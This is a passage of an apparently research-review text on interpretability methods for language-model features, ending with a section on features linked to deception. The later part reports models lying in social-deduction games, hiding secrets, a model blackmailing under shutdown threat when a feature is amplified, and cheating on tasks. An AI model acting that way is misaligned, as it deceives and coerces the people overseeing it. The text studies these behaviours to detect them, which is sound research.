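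ADAG therefore approximates structural equivalence, which groups substitutes, rather than regular equivalence, which groups analogues. For example, many of its clusters for the capital questions are for a single state, such as "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Las Vegas Nevada". Nothing in the output indicates that these clusters do the same kind of thing. The clusters that promote capitals in general are an exception, because their neurons appear on questions about many states.

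A researcher could find analogues by changing the entries in the profiles. All the capital questions have the same form, so "attribution to Dallas" could become "attribution to the city in the question", and "contribution to Austin" could become "contribution to the correct capital". Neurons for Texas and California could then have similar profiles even though they never appear together. The researcher would have to decide beforehand which tokens are of the same kind, as when merging columns in the toy network.

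Birardi and Paulo define a city, a state and a capital group for every question, then swap groups between questions to test whether, for example, the "Texas" and "California" groups are analogues. The high success rate is good evidence that many such pairs are. But they used the form of the question to decide which groups correspond, so the method did not discover the correspondence.

### A fair trial

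A fair trial would give every method the same model, features and pruned graphs. It would also use the same texts for working out what each feature does, so that no method scored higher just because it was given all 10,000 sums. The behaviours tested should include some that don't appear in published case studies, because a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the Dallas circuit.

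The group sizes should match too. Removing 97 features will usually change more than removing four, and small groups are more likely to be uniform. Fixing the number of groups, as Cao and colleagues did, isn't enough, because one method could put most features in a single group. The organisers could set a maximum size, or compare each grouping with random groupings with the same sizes and mix of layers.

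The methods would differ only in the information they use:

- activating texts alone
- activating texts and promoted tokens
- connections or attribution profiles, without any labels
- all of these together

The groups should then have to predict the results of interventions that no method has seen. Suppose researchers ablate every feature in a graph separately and record $\Delta_f$, the list of changes in the logits after removing feature $f$. They reveal the results for half of the features. For each hidden feature, the prediction $\hat{\Delta}_f$ is the average result for the revealed members of its group. A suitable score would be

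$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_f \lVert \Delta_f - \hat{\Delta}_f \rVert^2}{\sum_f \lVert \Delta_f - \bar{\Delta} \rVert^2}$$

where the sums cover the hidden features and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average result for all the revealed ones. A perfect grouping scores 1, and one that helps no more than ignoring the groups scores 0.

For example, suppose that removing the two revealed members of group A changes the logit of "Austin" by −1.0 and −0.8, and removing those of group B changes it by 0 and +0.2. The prediction for each group's hidden members is the group's average, which is −0.9 for A and +0.1 for B. Without groups, the prediction is the overall average of −0.4. If the hidden results are −0.7 for A and +0.1 for B, the squared errors total 0.04 with the groups and 0.34 without them, so $R$ is about 0.88. Calculating $R$ doesn't require group names or a language model as a judge.

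Ablation on the same prompt would still favour ADAG, because its output contributions already estimate how much each neuron adds to the logits. The trial should therefore include other interventions, such as changing a word in the prompt and predicting which features respond, or steering the features on new prompts. Researchers could also record changes in later features, not just in the answer.

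Substitutes and analogues need separate scores, the first based on joint ablations and the second on swaps. The swap test from Birardi and Paulo already includes matched random features and shuffled labels. Researchers would only have to choose the combination of groups and the strength beforehand, using practice prompts, instead of picking the best for each pair afterwards.

Cases where the two methods disagree would be the most informative, because many groups will be the same whether they come from labels or connections. Researchers could select pairs of features with similar connection profiles but unrelated labels, and pairs with similar labels but different connection profiles. If the pairs with similar connection profiles consistently had more similar effects on new prompts, connections would be the better guide to causal role. A group of features with unrelated labels but the same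 effects might be a mechanism that nobody had named.

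## Whether a feature keeps its role across prompts and dictionaries

Most of the evidence so far comes from one prompt, or from many prompts with the same form, and from one dictionary at a time. A role is useful for classifying a feature only if the feature keeps it on new prompts. The role should also reappear in another dictionary trained on the same model, since otherwise it may be an artifact of the dictionary rather than a property of the model.

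### One feature in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues studied the first requirement in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the effects on the output. They used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 65,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

For feature $j$ in context $c$, the SAE rebuilds the stream twice, once with all its features ($\bar{h}$) and once without feature $j$ ($\hat{h}_j$). The rest of the model then runs on each version, and the effect of removing the feature is

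$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}\big(\hat{h}_j^{(c)}\big) - \text{logits}\big(\bar{h}^{(c)}\big)$$

Both versions are reconstructions, so the comparison does not mix up removing the feature with replacing the original stream by an imperfect copy. Each effect is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary, and together a feature's effects form a cloud of points. To compare directions, the researchers scaled each effect to length 1, giving $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the dot products over all pairs:

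$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A score of 1 means that removal always changes the same tokens in the same proportions. Here are the effects of removing two invented features on three prompts:

| | "apple" | "car" | "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature A, prompt 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| feature A, prompt 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| feature A, prompt 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| feature B, prompt 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
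| feature B, prompt 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| feature B, prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Feature A scores 1, even though the size of its effect varies, and feature B scores 0. But if the right answers to the three prompts are "apple", "car" and "river", feature B has a simple role, which is to support whichever word is right.

A feature has only one decoder vector, so removing the feature always subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, though the amount varies. If the effects on the output point in different directions, the cause must be how the rest of the model uses the feature in each context.

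Hoang and colleagues counted a feature as having a single direction if it scored at least 0.8. They also looked for looser patterns, such as effects that point both ways along one line or that fit in two to eight dimensions. They called a cloud of effects diffuse if it spread over many dimensions, and undefined if it did not meet the criteria for any pattern, including diffuse.

### Features for facts and features for operations

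The study's terms "value-like" and "pointer-like" come from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer records where to find one. A value-like feature is tied to the same information in every context, as a feature for Paris would be. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever content the prompt supplies.

To find value-like features, the researchers used questions about which country a city is in. They searched for the features needed to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. To find pointer-like features, they used four tasks:

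- In a copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In a trigger-word task, the prompt assigns a label to certain words, for example "find" to "produce" and "smell". The model has to give the label when those words turn up among distractors.
- In a rule task, the model completes statements about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a".
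- In a translation task, the prompt sets the languages but the model has to know the vocabulary, so the task mixes both kinds of feature.

A feature qualified as pointer-like if it was active at the last token of at least 90% of the examples, spread across nearly all the prompt templates. The table combines the results from three SAEs and leaves out features with too few usable contexts:

| pattern of effects | pointer-like | value-like |
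|---|---|---|
| single direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| other simple pattern | 3 (1.3%) | 2,058 (19%) |
| diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| undefined | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |
| total | 239 | 10,632 |

(The pointer-like total adds up 12 sets, one for each task and SAE, so a feature can count more than once.)

Of the 80 pointer-like features with a classifiable pattern, 74 were diffuse. Value-like features had simple patterns more often, but hardly ever a single direction. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a feature for France might not have one because removing it could make another country or language more likely, or only change the grammar, depending on the sentence.

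The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than the evidence that single directions are rare in both. The value-like set for one SAE had 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. The rule for pointer-like features selects only those that are active on nearly every example of tasks whose answers keep changing. Such features are unlikely to push towards one fixed answer, so the difference between the groups is partly a result of the selection rule. More than half of each group was also undefined, and all the features came from one layer of one small model.

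### Why output labels fail too

Diffuse effects can still be strong. Hoang and colleagues removed all of a task's pointer-like features together at the last token, using examples the model had answered correctly. In one SAE, removing the nine pointer-like features for the trigger-word task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random choices.

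An activation label would not have predicted this. Features active at the end of almost every prompt might get a label such as "end of a pattern-matching question", which could be accurate without indicating what the features contribute.

An output label would do no better. The quick kind depends only on the feature's decoder vector, so it is the same in every context. Averaging the measured changes over many prompts doesn't help either. For feature B, the averages are −0.67 for "apple", −0.17 for "car" and −0.33 for "river", which looks like a weak effect on three unrelated words. Steering a feature on a single prompt gives a clear result, but it may not hold on other prompts.

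Describing a feature's role relative to the prompt might work better. If the columns of the table were "the right answer" and "other words", feature B would score 1. The same kind of change let the Texas and California features count as analogues in the toy network. Hoang and colleagues kept the columns fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether a feature consistently supports one operation or has erratic effects.

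There is some evidence that the operations are real. In the SAE with nine trigger-word features, four of them were also among the five copying features, although the two tasks use different formats. This is an overlap of 0.40 (shared features divided by all distinct features in the two sets). None of the pointer-like features was in the value-like set for the same SAE. In the SAE whose value-like set covers a fifth of the dictionary, about one in five would have been in that set by chance. Part of this separation may again come from the selection rules, since a feature that is active on every prompt is of little use for swapping one country for another.

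### Whether a task keeps using the same features

A feature can also fail to be a stable type by dropping out of the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often this happens. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the units that appear in at least half of the individual circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

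$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They also measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit with how much it loses when they remove the circuits of the five other tasks. The six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, completing a sentence with the right name, finding a colour in a passage, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

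In five models, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent but not specific to their task. With one way of estimating contributions, their median reuse was 88.6%, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific, with an accuracy gap of 29.4 points on the same comparison, but their median reuse was only 3.9%.

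SAE features might have offered the best of both. Li and Subramani tried them on Gemma-2-2B, using Google's public SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer:

| unit | reuse | specificity gap, as % of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3 |

The features behaved much like neurons, though their circuits were about a tenth of the size (226 units on average, compared with 2,242). Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where feature reuse was 41%, compared with 4% for neurons. Feature reuse was only 2 to 5% on logic and the science questions. When a feature had to appear in three quarters of the examples, instead of half, to count as reused, reuse was at most 8.4% on any task.

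Reuse can be low even when every feature keeps its role, because it counts only identical features, not analogous ones. Suppose three circuits for questions about capitals each contain "capital" and "say a capital", plus a state and its own capital: "Texas" and "say Austin", "California" and "say Sacramento", "Georgia" and "say Atlanta". Only the first two features appear in at least half the circuits, so reuse is 50%, even though the model does the same thing each time and no feature changes its role.

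The name task may be a real example. Li and Subramani removed the 256 features shared by at least half the examples, and the model still answered every question correctly. When they removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. This fits the earlier finding of features for particular names in GPT-2 small. However, an example's top 10% is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, so the second ablation was much larger than the first, and the paper reports no random control of that size for it.

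Whether a component counts as part of, say, the addition circuit also depends partly on how researchers estimate its contribution. Li and Subramani used two estimation methods throughout. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The contrast between large and small units held for both methods.

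### Groups that change with the prompt

Birardi and Paulo, who use probe prompts to group features, similarly asked whether their rules put a feature in the same group both times when it appears in the graphs for two subjects, such as Dallas and Oakland.

| questions about | same group | group renamed for the new subject | inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| state capitals | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
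| authors of books | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| founders of companies | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| painters | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

The high rate of inconsistency for books may come from how the rules match literary names. The groups are also based on where a feature is most active, so the table measures whether a feature's label is stable, which may not show whether its effects are stable.

Between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 29 shared features changed groups, and 15 moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". A feature that specifically promoted "Austin" should not become a "say Sacramento" feature. These features are probably active just before any capital, and the rules named them after the word that came next. They may be pointer-like features that look value-like when a researcher examines only one prompt. Removing them on both prompts would show whether they support the right capital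 each time.

Pairs of graphs within a subject area shared 29 to 47% of the features that appeared in either graph. This overlap seems to measure how similar the graphs are for different subjects, such as Dallas and Oakland, because the number of pairs Birardi and Paulo list matches the number of ways to pair two different subjects. They nevertheless present it as evidence that features survive rewording. Early layers overlapped 1.4 to 3 times as much as late ones, which makes sense if the model processes similar questions in similar ways before producing different answers.

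### A different dictionary

The second requirement is that a role survives a change of dictionary. Hoang and colleagues compared three SAEs for the same layer. Besides a standard ReLU version and a TopK version, which keeps only the strongest few features, they used a Matryoshka version. It also has to rebuild the stream from smaller subsets of its features, which encourages some of them to stay general. Each cell gives the number of pointer-like features removed, the accuracy afterwards and, in brackets, the average accuracy after removing matched controls:

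| task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| trigger words | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| made-up rules | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

The selected features mattered more than the controls in all 12 cases, so the general finding does not depend on one SAE, but the roles of individual features may. Someone with only the ReLU dictionary would conclude that five features contribute a little to copying, while someone with only the TopK dictionary would find five that account for a third of the accuracy, even though the model is the same. Perhaps the ReLU dictionary spreads the operation over many features that are each active too rarely to qualify.

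Hoang and colleagues did not match features across the three dictionaries, so it isn't clear whether the nine TopK features for trigger words correspond to any of the 25 ReLU features. One could remove each set on the same prompts and compare how the logits change. If the changes were similar, the role would belong to something in the model that the two dictionaries divide differently, and a group of features would be a better unit to classify than a single feature.

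Dictionary size also matters, because a general feature often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as the "say 'during'" features did. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases. The general feature might then represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The label "US cities" would seem correct on most text, but removing the feature would not change the model's answer to a question about New York.

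Splitting does not seem to explain the low reuse of features, though. When Li and Subramani repeated three tasks with dictionaries four times as large, reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on the third, addition. They chose the three tasks where reuse had been highest, so the result may not apply to the others.

Retraining an SAE of the same size from a different random start is a more basic test. Li and Subramani work mainly with neurons partly because of known problems with SAE features, including poor consistency, splitting and absorption. A neuron is part of the model, so training a new dictionary can't remove its role. To meet the fly researchers' standard for cell types, a feature's closest match in the retrained dictionary would need to have the same causes and effects. Similar labels would not be enough, since the two "green" features had similar labels within a single dictionary.

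### Dictionaries that are partly random

A dictionary can also pass common tests without having learned much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder frozen at its random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing (changing a particular fact by changing features) and sparse probing (predicting a property of the text from a few features).

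The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions per token, so a dictionary of 65,000 features has about 28 features for every dimension. With so many to choose from, a search for features that change a given answer may succeed even if none of them is a natural part of the model.

Removing those nine directions does stop the model from doing the trigger-word task, but the finding weakens the case for treating each direction as a unit with its own role. The matched controls don't help with this, because they came from the same trained dictionary. They show that the chosen features matter more than other features, which could also be true in a partly random dictionary. A better control would repeat the whole procedure, including the feature search and the labelling, on a partly random dictionary. If the resulting roles were equally convincing, they would probably reflect the procedure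 more than the model.

Activation labels face a similar problem. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that SAEs could get similar label scores whether the transformer was trained or had random weights. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature represents anything the model has learned.

### Unexplained error in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs cover only part of the computation, which also weakens the roles derived from them. Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes, which influence later features but are themselves unexplained.

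Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is stricter. It is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without passing through an error. For one example prompt, the scores were:

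| | completeness | replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The cross-layer transcoder is meant to reduce this gap, and it helps most with complete paths. Simplifying the graph for a reader then loses some of that gain. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the public hand-made diagram has 21 features in five groups and a replacement score of 0.30. Birardi and Paulo reached 0.53 by grouping 458 features. The hand-made diagram therefore shows a feature's role in less than a third of the traced influence, and the feature may do other things in the rest.

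Errors are worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but may not bring the substitute model closer to the original model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found that substitutes with larger dictionaries reproduced the size of a disturbance's effects less accurately. The mismatch between the two models' responses also grows from layer to layer, so a role that depends on a long path through the graph is less certain than one that depends on a single step.

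### Attention and inactive features

The graphs also hold attention fixed, which is a particular problem for pointer-like features because a transformer uses attention to find a word before copying it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the right option is "(B) 1945". The graph traces the answer back to features for the letter B but does not show how the model chose B over the other letters. The researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option, whichever it is, and confirmed by intervention that they affect the answer. Their effect depends on where the model attends, so the standard graph leaves it out.

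Ameisen and colleagues proposed explaining attention scores by pairs of features. Suppose an SAE has split the stream into features with activations $z$ and decoder vectors $f$. Leaving aside errors, constant terms and rescaling, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is

$$\sum_{i,\,j} z_i^{(q)}\, z_j^{(k)} \;\big(W_Q f_i\big) \cdot \big(W_K f_j\big)$$

Each term is the contribution of one feature at $q$ paired with one at $k$. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the text with a feature on "Sally" that indicates the previous word was "Aunt". The number of terms makes this difficult, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also produce an attention pattern together, so that no single head's pairs explain it.

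Liu and Deng (2026) computed attention projections from the same products, but for the whole dictionary instead of one prompt, so the projections don't show which pairs mattered for a particular answer. Birardi and Paulo let attention change during their swaps, which makes a successful swap better evidence about the real model. But their groups still came from graphs that held attention fixed, and they think this mismatch may explain some of the failed swaps.

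Inactive features need a different method because the graph omits them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that features for familiar people switch off. They are missing from the graph for a question about Michael Jordan, although their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining features that were active on either. This works only if the researcher can guess which prompts to compare. For a more general search, Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on.

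## Features involved in deception and related misconduct

Features involved in deception are hard to identify from the text that activates them, because a successful lie reads like an ordinary true statement. Labeling features by that text is more likely to identify those that represent deception as a topic, since a news report about fraud contains words such as "scam" and "misled". Anthropic's researchers found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but warned on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

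### Representing deception and performing it

A feature can be related to deception in at least three ways, which give different results in experiments:

| the feature… | on a news report about fraud | while the model lies | if researchers remove it during the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| represents the topic | active | perhaps inactive | the model still lies |
| registers the lie | perhaps inactive | active | the model still lies |
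| helps to produce the lie | perhaps inactive | active | the lie becomes less likely, unless other features substitute |

A feature that activates on lies can be used to detect them, but preventing a lie requires changing something that helps produce it.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that detecting deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and controlling it worked best with activations from different token positions. The study used directions in the model's activation space rather than dictionary features. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to. On the second kind, which tested "spontaneous" deception, a classifier that read the model's activations during its response distinguished deceptive from honest answers with 93% accuracy. A classifier that read the last token of the prompt reached 53%, close to chance.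 But directions taken from that last token worked best for steering. When Luikham subtracted one of them on prompts where the model had made something up, 86% of the answers became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. There were few such prompts, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large.

### The Secret Agenda game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception labels with a game based on Secret Hitler, a board game about hidden loyalties. The model receives a made-up transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the secret leader of the Fascist team, which wins if the other players elect the leader president. Two players ask whether it is Liberal or Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces this, and a new president can pardon offenders. A model that claims to be Liberal is lying, so the outcome is easy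 to score.

All 38 models lied at least once. This is a lenient measure, since models had between 2 and 30 trials each, and Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. The result shows that many models will lie when a game rewards it, but not how often they lie without such encouragement.

The researchers then looked at features with automatic labels about deception, using Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature about secrecy was reliably active. However, some of the examples came from an earlier study of insider trading in which GPT-4 had written the lies. Gemma was only reading those lies, so a feature that helps it produce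 lies would not be expected to be active.

The steering tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a feature dictionary from the company Goodfire and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They covered more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, identity and concealment. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was secretly the leader of the Slugs, even with the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its lowest or highest setting. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it did work for ordinary topics.

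There were a few exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent.
- Amplifying a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that sounded like public apologies.
- Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.

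The second exception is a feature that affected honesty despite having an unrelated label. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly chose features by searching for relevant labels, so they would have missed others like it. They also give examples rather than success rates. Amplifying a deception feature could reveal little in this game because the model was already lying.

### Unlabelled activations taken together

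DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results when they ignored the labels and used the whole pattern of feature activations, but they did this on a different task. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and the rest, which they counted as refusals. They then ranked each feature by

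$$\left|\,\bar{a}_{\text{trade}} - \bar{a}_{\text{refuse}}\,\right|$$

where the two terms are the feature's average activations for each kind of response. Heatmaps of the top features, and a two-dimensional map that places similar activation patterns close together, showed clear separation between trading and refusing. The pattern was similar with a dictionary for a smaller Llama model.

This is weak evidence about deception. Making an illegal trade is misconduct, but the lie in the original insider-trading scenario came later, when the model hid its reasons from a manager. The top features in the smaller dictionary concerned quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They may only distinguish text about making a trade from text about declining one. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would also differ between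 the groups by chance, and the researchers did not test the pattern on new prompts.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) made a fairer comparison by training deception detectors on Gemma-2-27B's SAE features and on the raw activations at the same layer. Detectors trained on the features did about as well, with slightly lower scores in most cases. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information needed for detection, but dividing the activations into features did not make deception easier to detect.

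### Why the labelled features failed

One explanation is that the labels were wrong, or named a topic when the researchers needed a role. A study of another game supports this. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play a game in which two impostors try to avoid discovery by five crewmates. They tested features from Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B by how well each one separated impostors from crewmates. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a feature ranks a random impostor example above a random crewmate example, so 0.5 is chance and a score near 0 means that the feature separates them in reverse:

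| activation label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The second and fourth labels are similar, but the features behave in opposite ways. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the last feature may respond when someone is analysing deception rather than practising it. The high scores do not prove that the other features detect lying, because an impostor's prompt states its role. When the researchers steered the model with the top features, small changes had no effect on the impostors and large ones made them hallucinate.

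However, the labels are somewhat informative about effects. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered features from Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, including the "tactical deception" feature that failed in the snail game. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 when they suppressed deception and roleplay features and 0.20 when they amplified them. They compared suppression with amplification, so the gap could come from amplification damaging the answers. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may also be an honest mistake. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that deception detectors trained on other data did not work on TruthfulQA, probably because the model was not trying to deceive.

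A second explanation is that the dictionary lacks the necessary feature. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that a dictionary usually retains the information needed to detect deception, but the step that produces a lie could still occur elsewhere in the model. Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 70B covers only layer 50. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports that a small set of layers and attention heads caused lying in the models it tested, so an SAE on one layer could miss much of the mechanism.

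The third possibility is that deception depends on many features, so changing one has little effect. Faiaz (2026), a student research poster, describes ten features that were consistently involved in deception. Removing any one of them did not make the model truthful, but reversing all ten did. Three had labels about correctness, and suppressing those made the deception stronger. This is a small study, and reversing ten features at once is a severe intervention. By contrast, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few features that were almost always active under one kind of instruction, truthful or deceptive, and inactive under the other. But the researchers picked the features that differed most, and the instruction could activate such features without their helping the model follow it.

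The deception features might also have been correctly inactive. Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether a model playing a deceptive character has any deceptive intent or is just following instructions in a fictional setting. Claiming to be a Snail is a normal move in a game about bluffing, so a feature for genuine attempts to mislead a user might not activate there, even if it does elsewhere.

These explanations could all be partly true. To separate them, researchers could measure how much each active feature contributes to the lie, in which the model says "Snail" rather than "Slug", remove the main contributors individually and together, and only then read their labels. If a few features with unrelated labels caused the lie, the problem would be the labels. If no set of features from the dictionary had much effect on the lie without damaging the text, the problem would more likely be the dictionary.

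### Features for keeping a secret

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, July 2026) came closer to this approach. The researchers gave 100 prompts to Qwen3-4B, a small model. Each prompt contained a secret string of characters and said that it should stay hidden, and the user then asked for it. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the secret.

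To find relevant features, they built attribution graphs and started from words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential". They followed the connections towards the output and noted features whose labels concerned secrecy, concealment or negation. They then steered these features and kept those that flipped the answer between hiding and revealing the secret. This gave a list of 112 features, of which only 108 are distinct because some appear more than once under different names.

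The main test used the ten features that were active on the most prompts. Positive steering added five times a feature's activation, making it six times as strong, and negative steering subtracted the same amount, leaving it at minus four times its normal value. The results were:

| steering of the ten features | hidden secrets that the model now revealed | revealed secrets that it now hid |
|---|---|---|
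| negative | 100% | 0% |
| positive | 50% | 21% |

Negative steering worked as expected, but positive steering made the model reveal half the secrets it would otherwise have hidden. Amplifying these features should not have done that if they simply promoted concealment. Such strong steering may have disrupted the answer or made the secret itself more prominent.

For comparison, Lim and colleagues steered 100 random groups of ten features from the rest of their list. The top ten had a significantly larger effect. But the steering multiplies a feature's existing activation, so it does nothing to an inactive feature. The top ten were each active on 55 to 95% of the prompts, and the others were active less often. Part of the difference in effect therefore comes from how often the features were active, regardless of their causal role.

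The selection also makes the broadest conclusion circular. Lim and colleagues kept features because steering them flipped the answer, then used the same 100 prompts to show that steering them flips the answer, so some success was guaranteed. The comparison with random groups is less circular, since every feature on the list had passed the same test, but it can only show that some of the selected features matter more than others, not that features about secrecy matter more than other equally active features. Because the researchers also selected features by label, the study could not have found a concealment feature with a misleading label.

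A second experiment avoids some of this circularity. Among the top ten features, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" had the most outgoing connections, each leading to six of the others, so Lim and colleagues predicted that the pair would have a strong effect. Steering the two features negatively revealed every hidden secret, compared with 45.8% on average for the control pairs. Steering them positively hid 17.3% of the revealed secrets, compared with 3.7% for the control pairs.

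Here the researchers chose two of the ten features by their connections, not by the outcome. This is some evidence that connections can identify the more influential features in a group. Frequency could again be part of the reason, because a connection counted only if it appeared on at least 30% of prompts, and these two features were among the three most common. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because "Negation and inability" was active on 91 prompts and had no outgoing connections to the rest of the group.

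Researchers could remove the circularity by selecting features on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half, with new secrets and wording. The controls should include features that are unrelated to secrecy but active as often as the selected ones.

Even a successful test would not show what the features do. Many of the listed features are in the first ten layers and have labels such as "secret" or "hidden", so they may just represent those words in the prompt. If so, reversing them could have much the same effect as deleting the instruction to keep the secret, and without that instruction the model would answer the question.

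The model in this study was also following its prompt. Withholding information can be deceptive, and researchers at Anthropic point out that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. But features for obeying an instruction to keep a secret may not be involved when a model withholds something on its own initiative. In Luikham's experiments, the directions for instructed and spontaneous omission had a cosine similarity of 0.44 during the response, so they overlapped only partly.

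### Desperation and blackmail

The Anthropic interpretability researchers who compared the two "green" features also tried their method on a case of serious misconduct. In a test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses.

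The researchers found several features related to desperation, with similar activating texts and output tokens. Only one had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features about discussing desperation. Amplifying the first feature made Haiku commit blackmail, which it had previously refused to do. Amplifying the others did not.

This is the clearest published example of connections distinguishing features that represent misconduct from one that can produce it. It is also consistent with the researchers' ranking test on look-alike features, where using connections gave a modest gain. But they present the result as informal and do not report how many features they tried, how often the steered model chose blackmail, or whether they chose the feature by its connections before seeing the effect of steering.

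The experiment also doesn't show how the feature works, or whether it causes blackmail in models that choose blackmail without steering. The feature might add a motive for blackmail, or it might stop Haiku from recognising the test. The researchers could check by recording whether the steered model still describes the scenario as a test.

The name "desperation" may be misleading too. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses a related "desperation" direction that Anthropic studied in other Claude models. Its activation rose when a model could not find a way to complete a task and fell when the model found one, even if it was cheating. Steering with the direction increased cheating without making the text sound desperate. Peiris suggests that the direction may represent a situation with few options left, which people often describe in emotional language. A feature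 that represents such a situation could also lead to blackmail.

### Transgression features in Claude Mythos Preview

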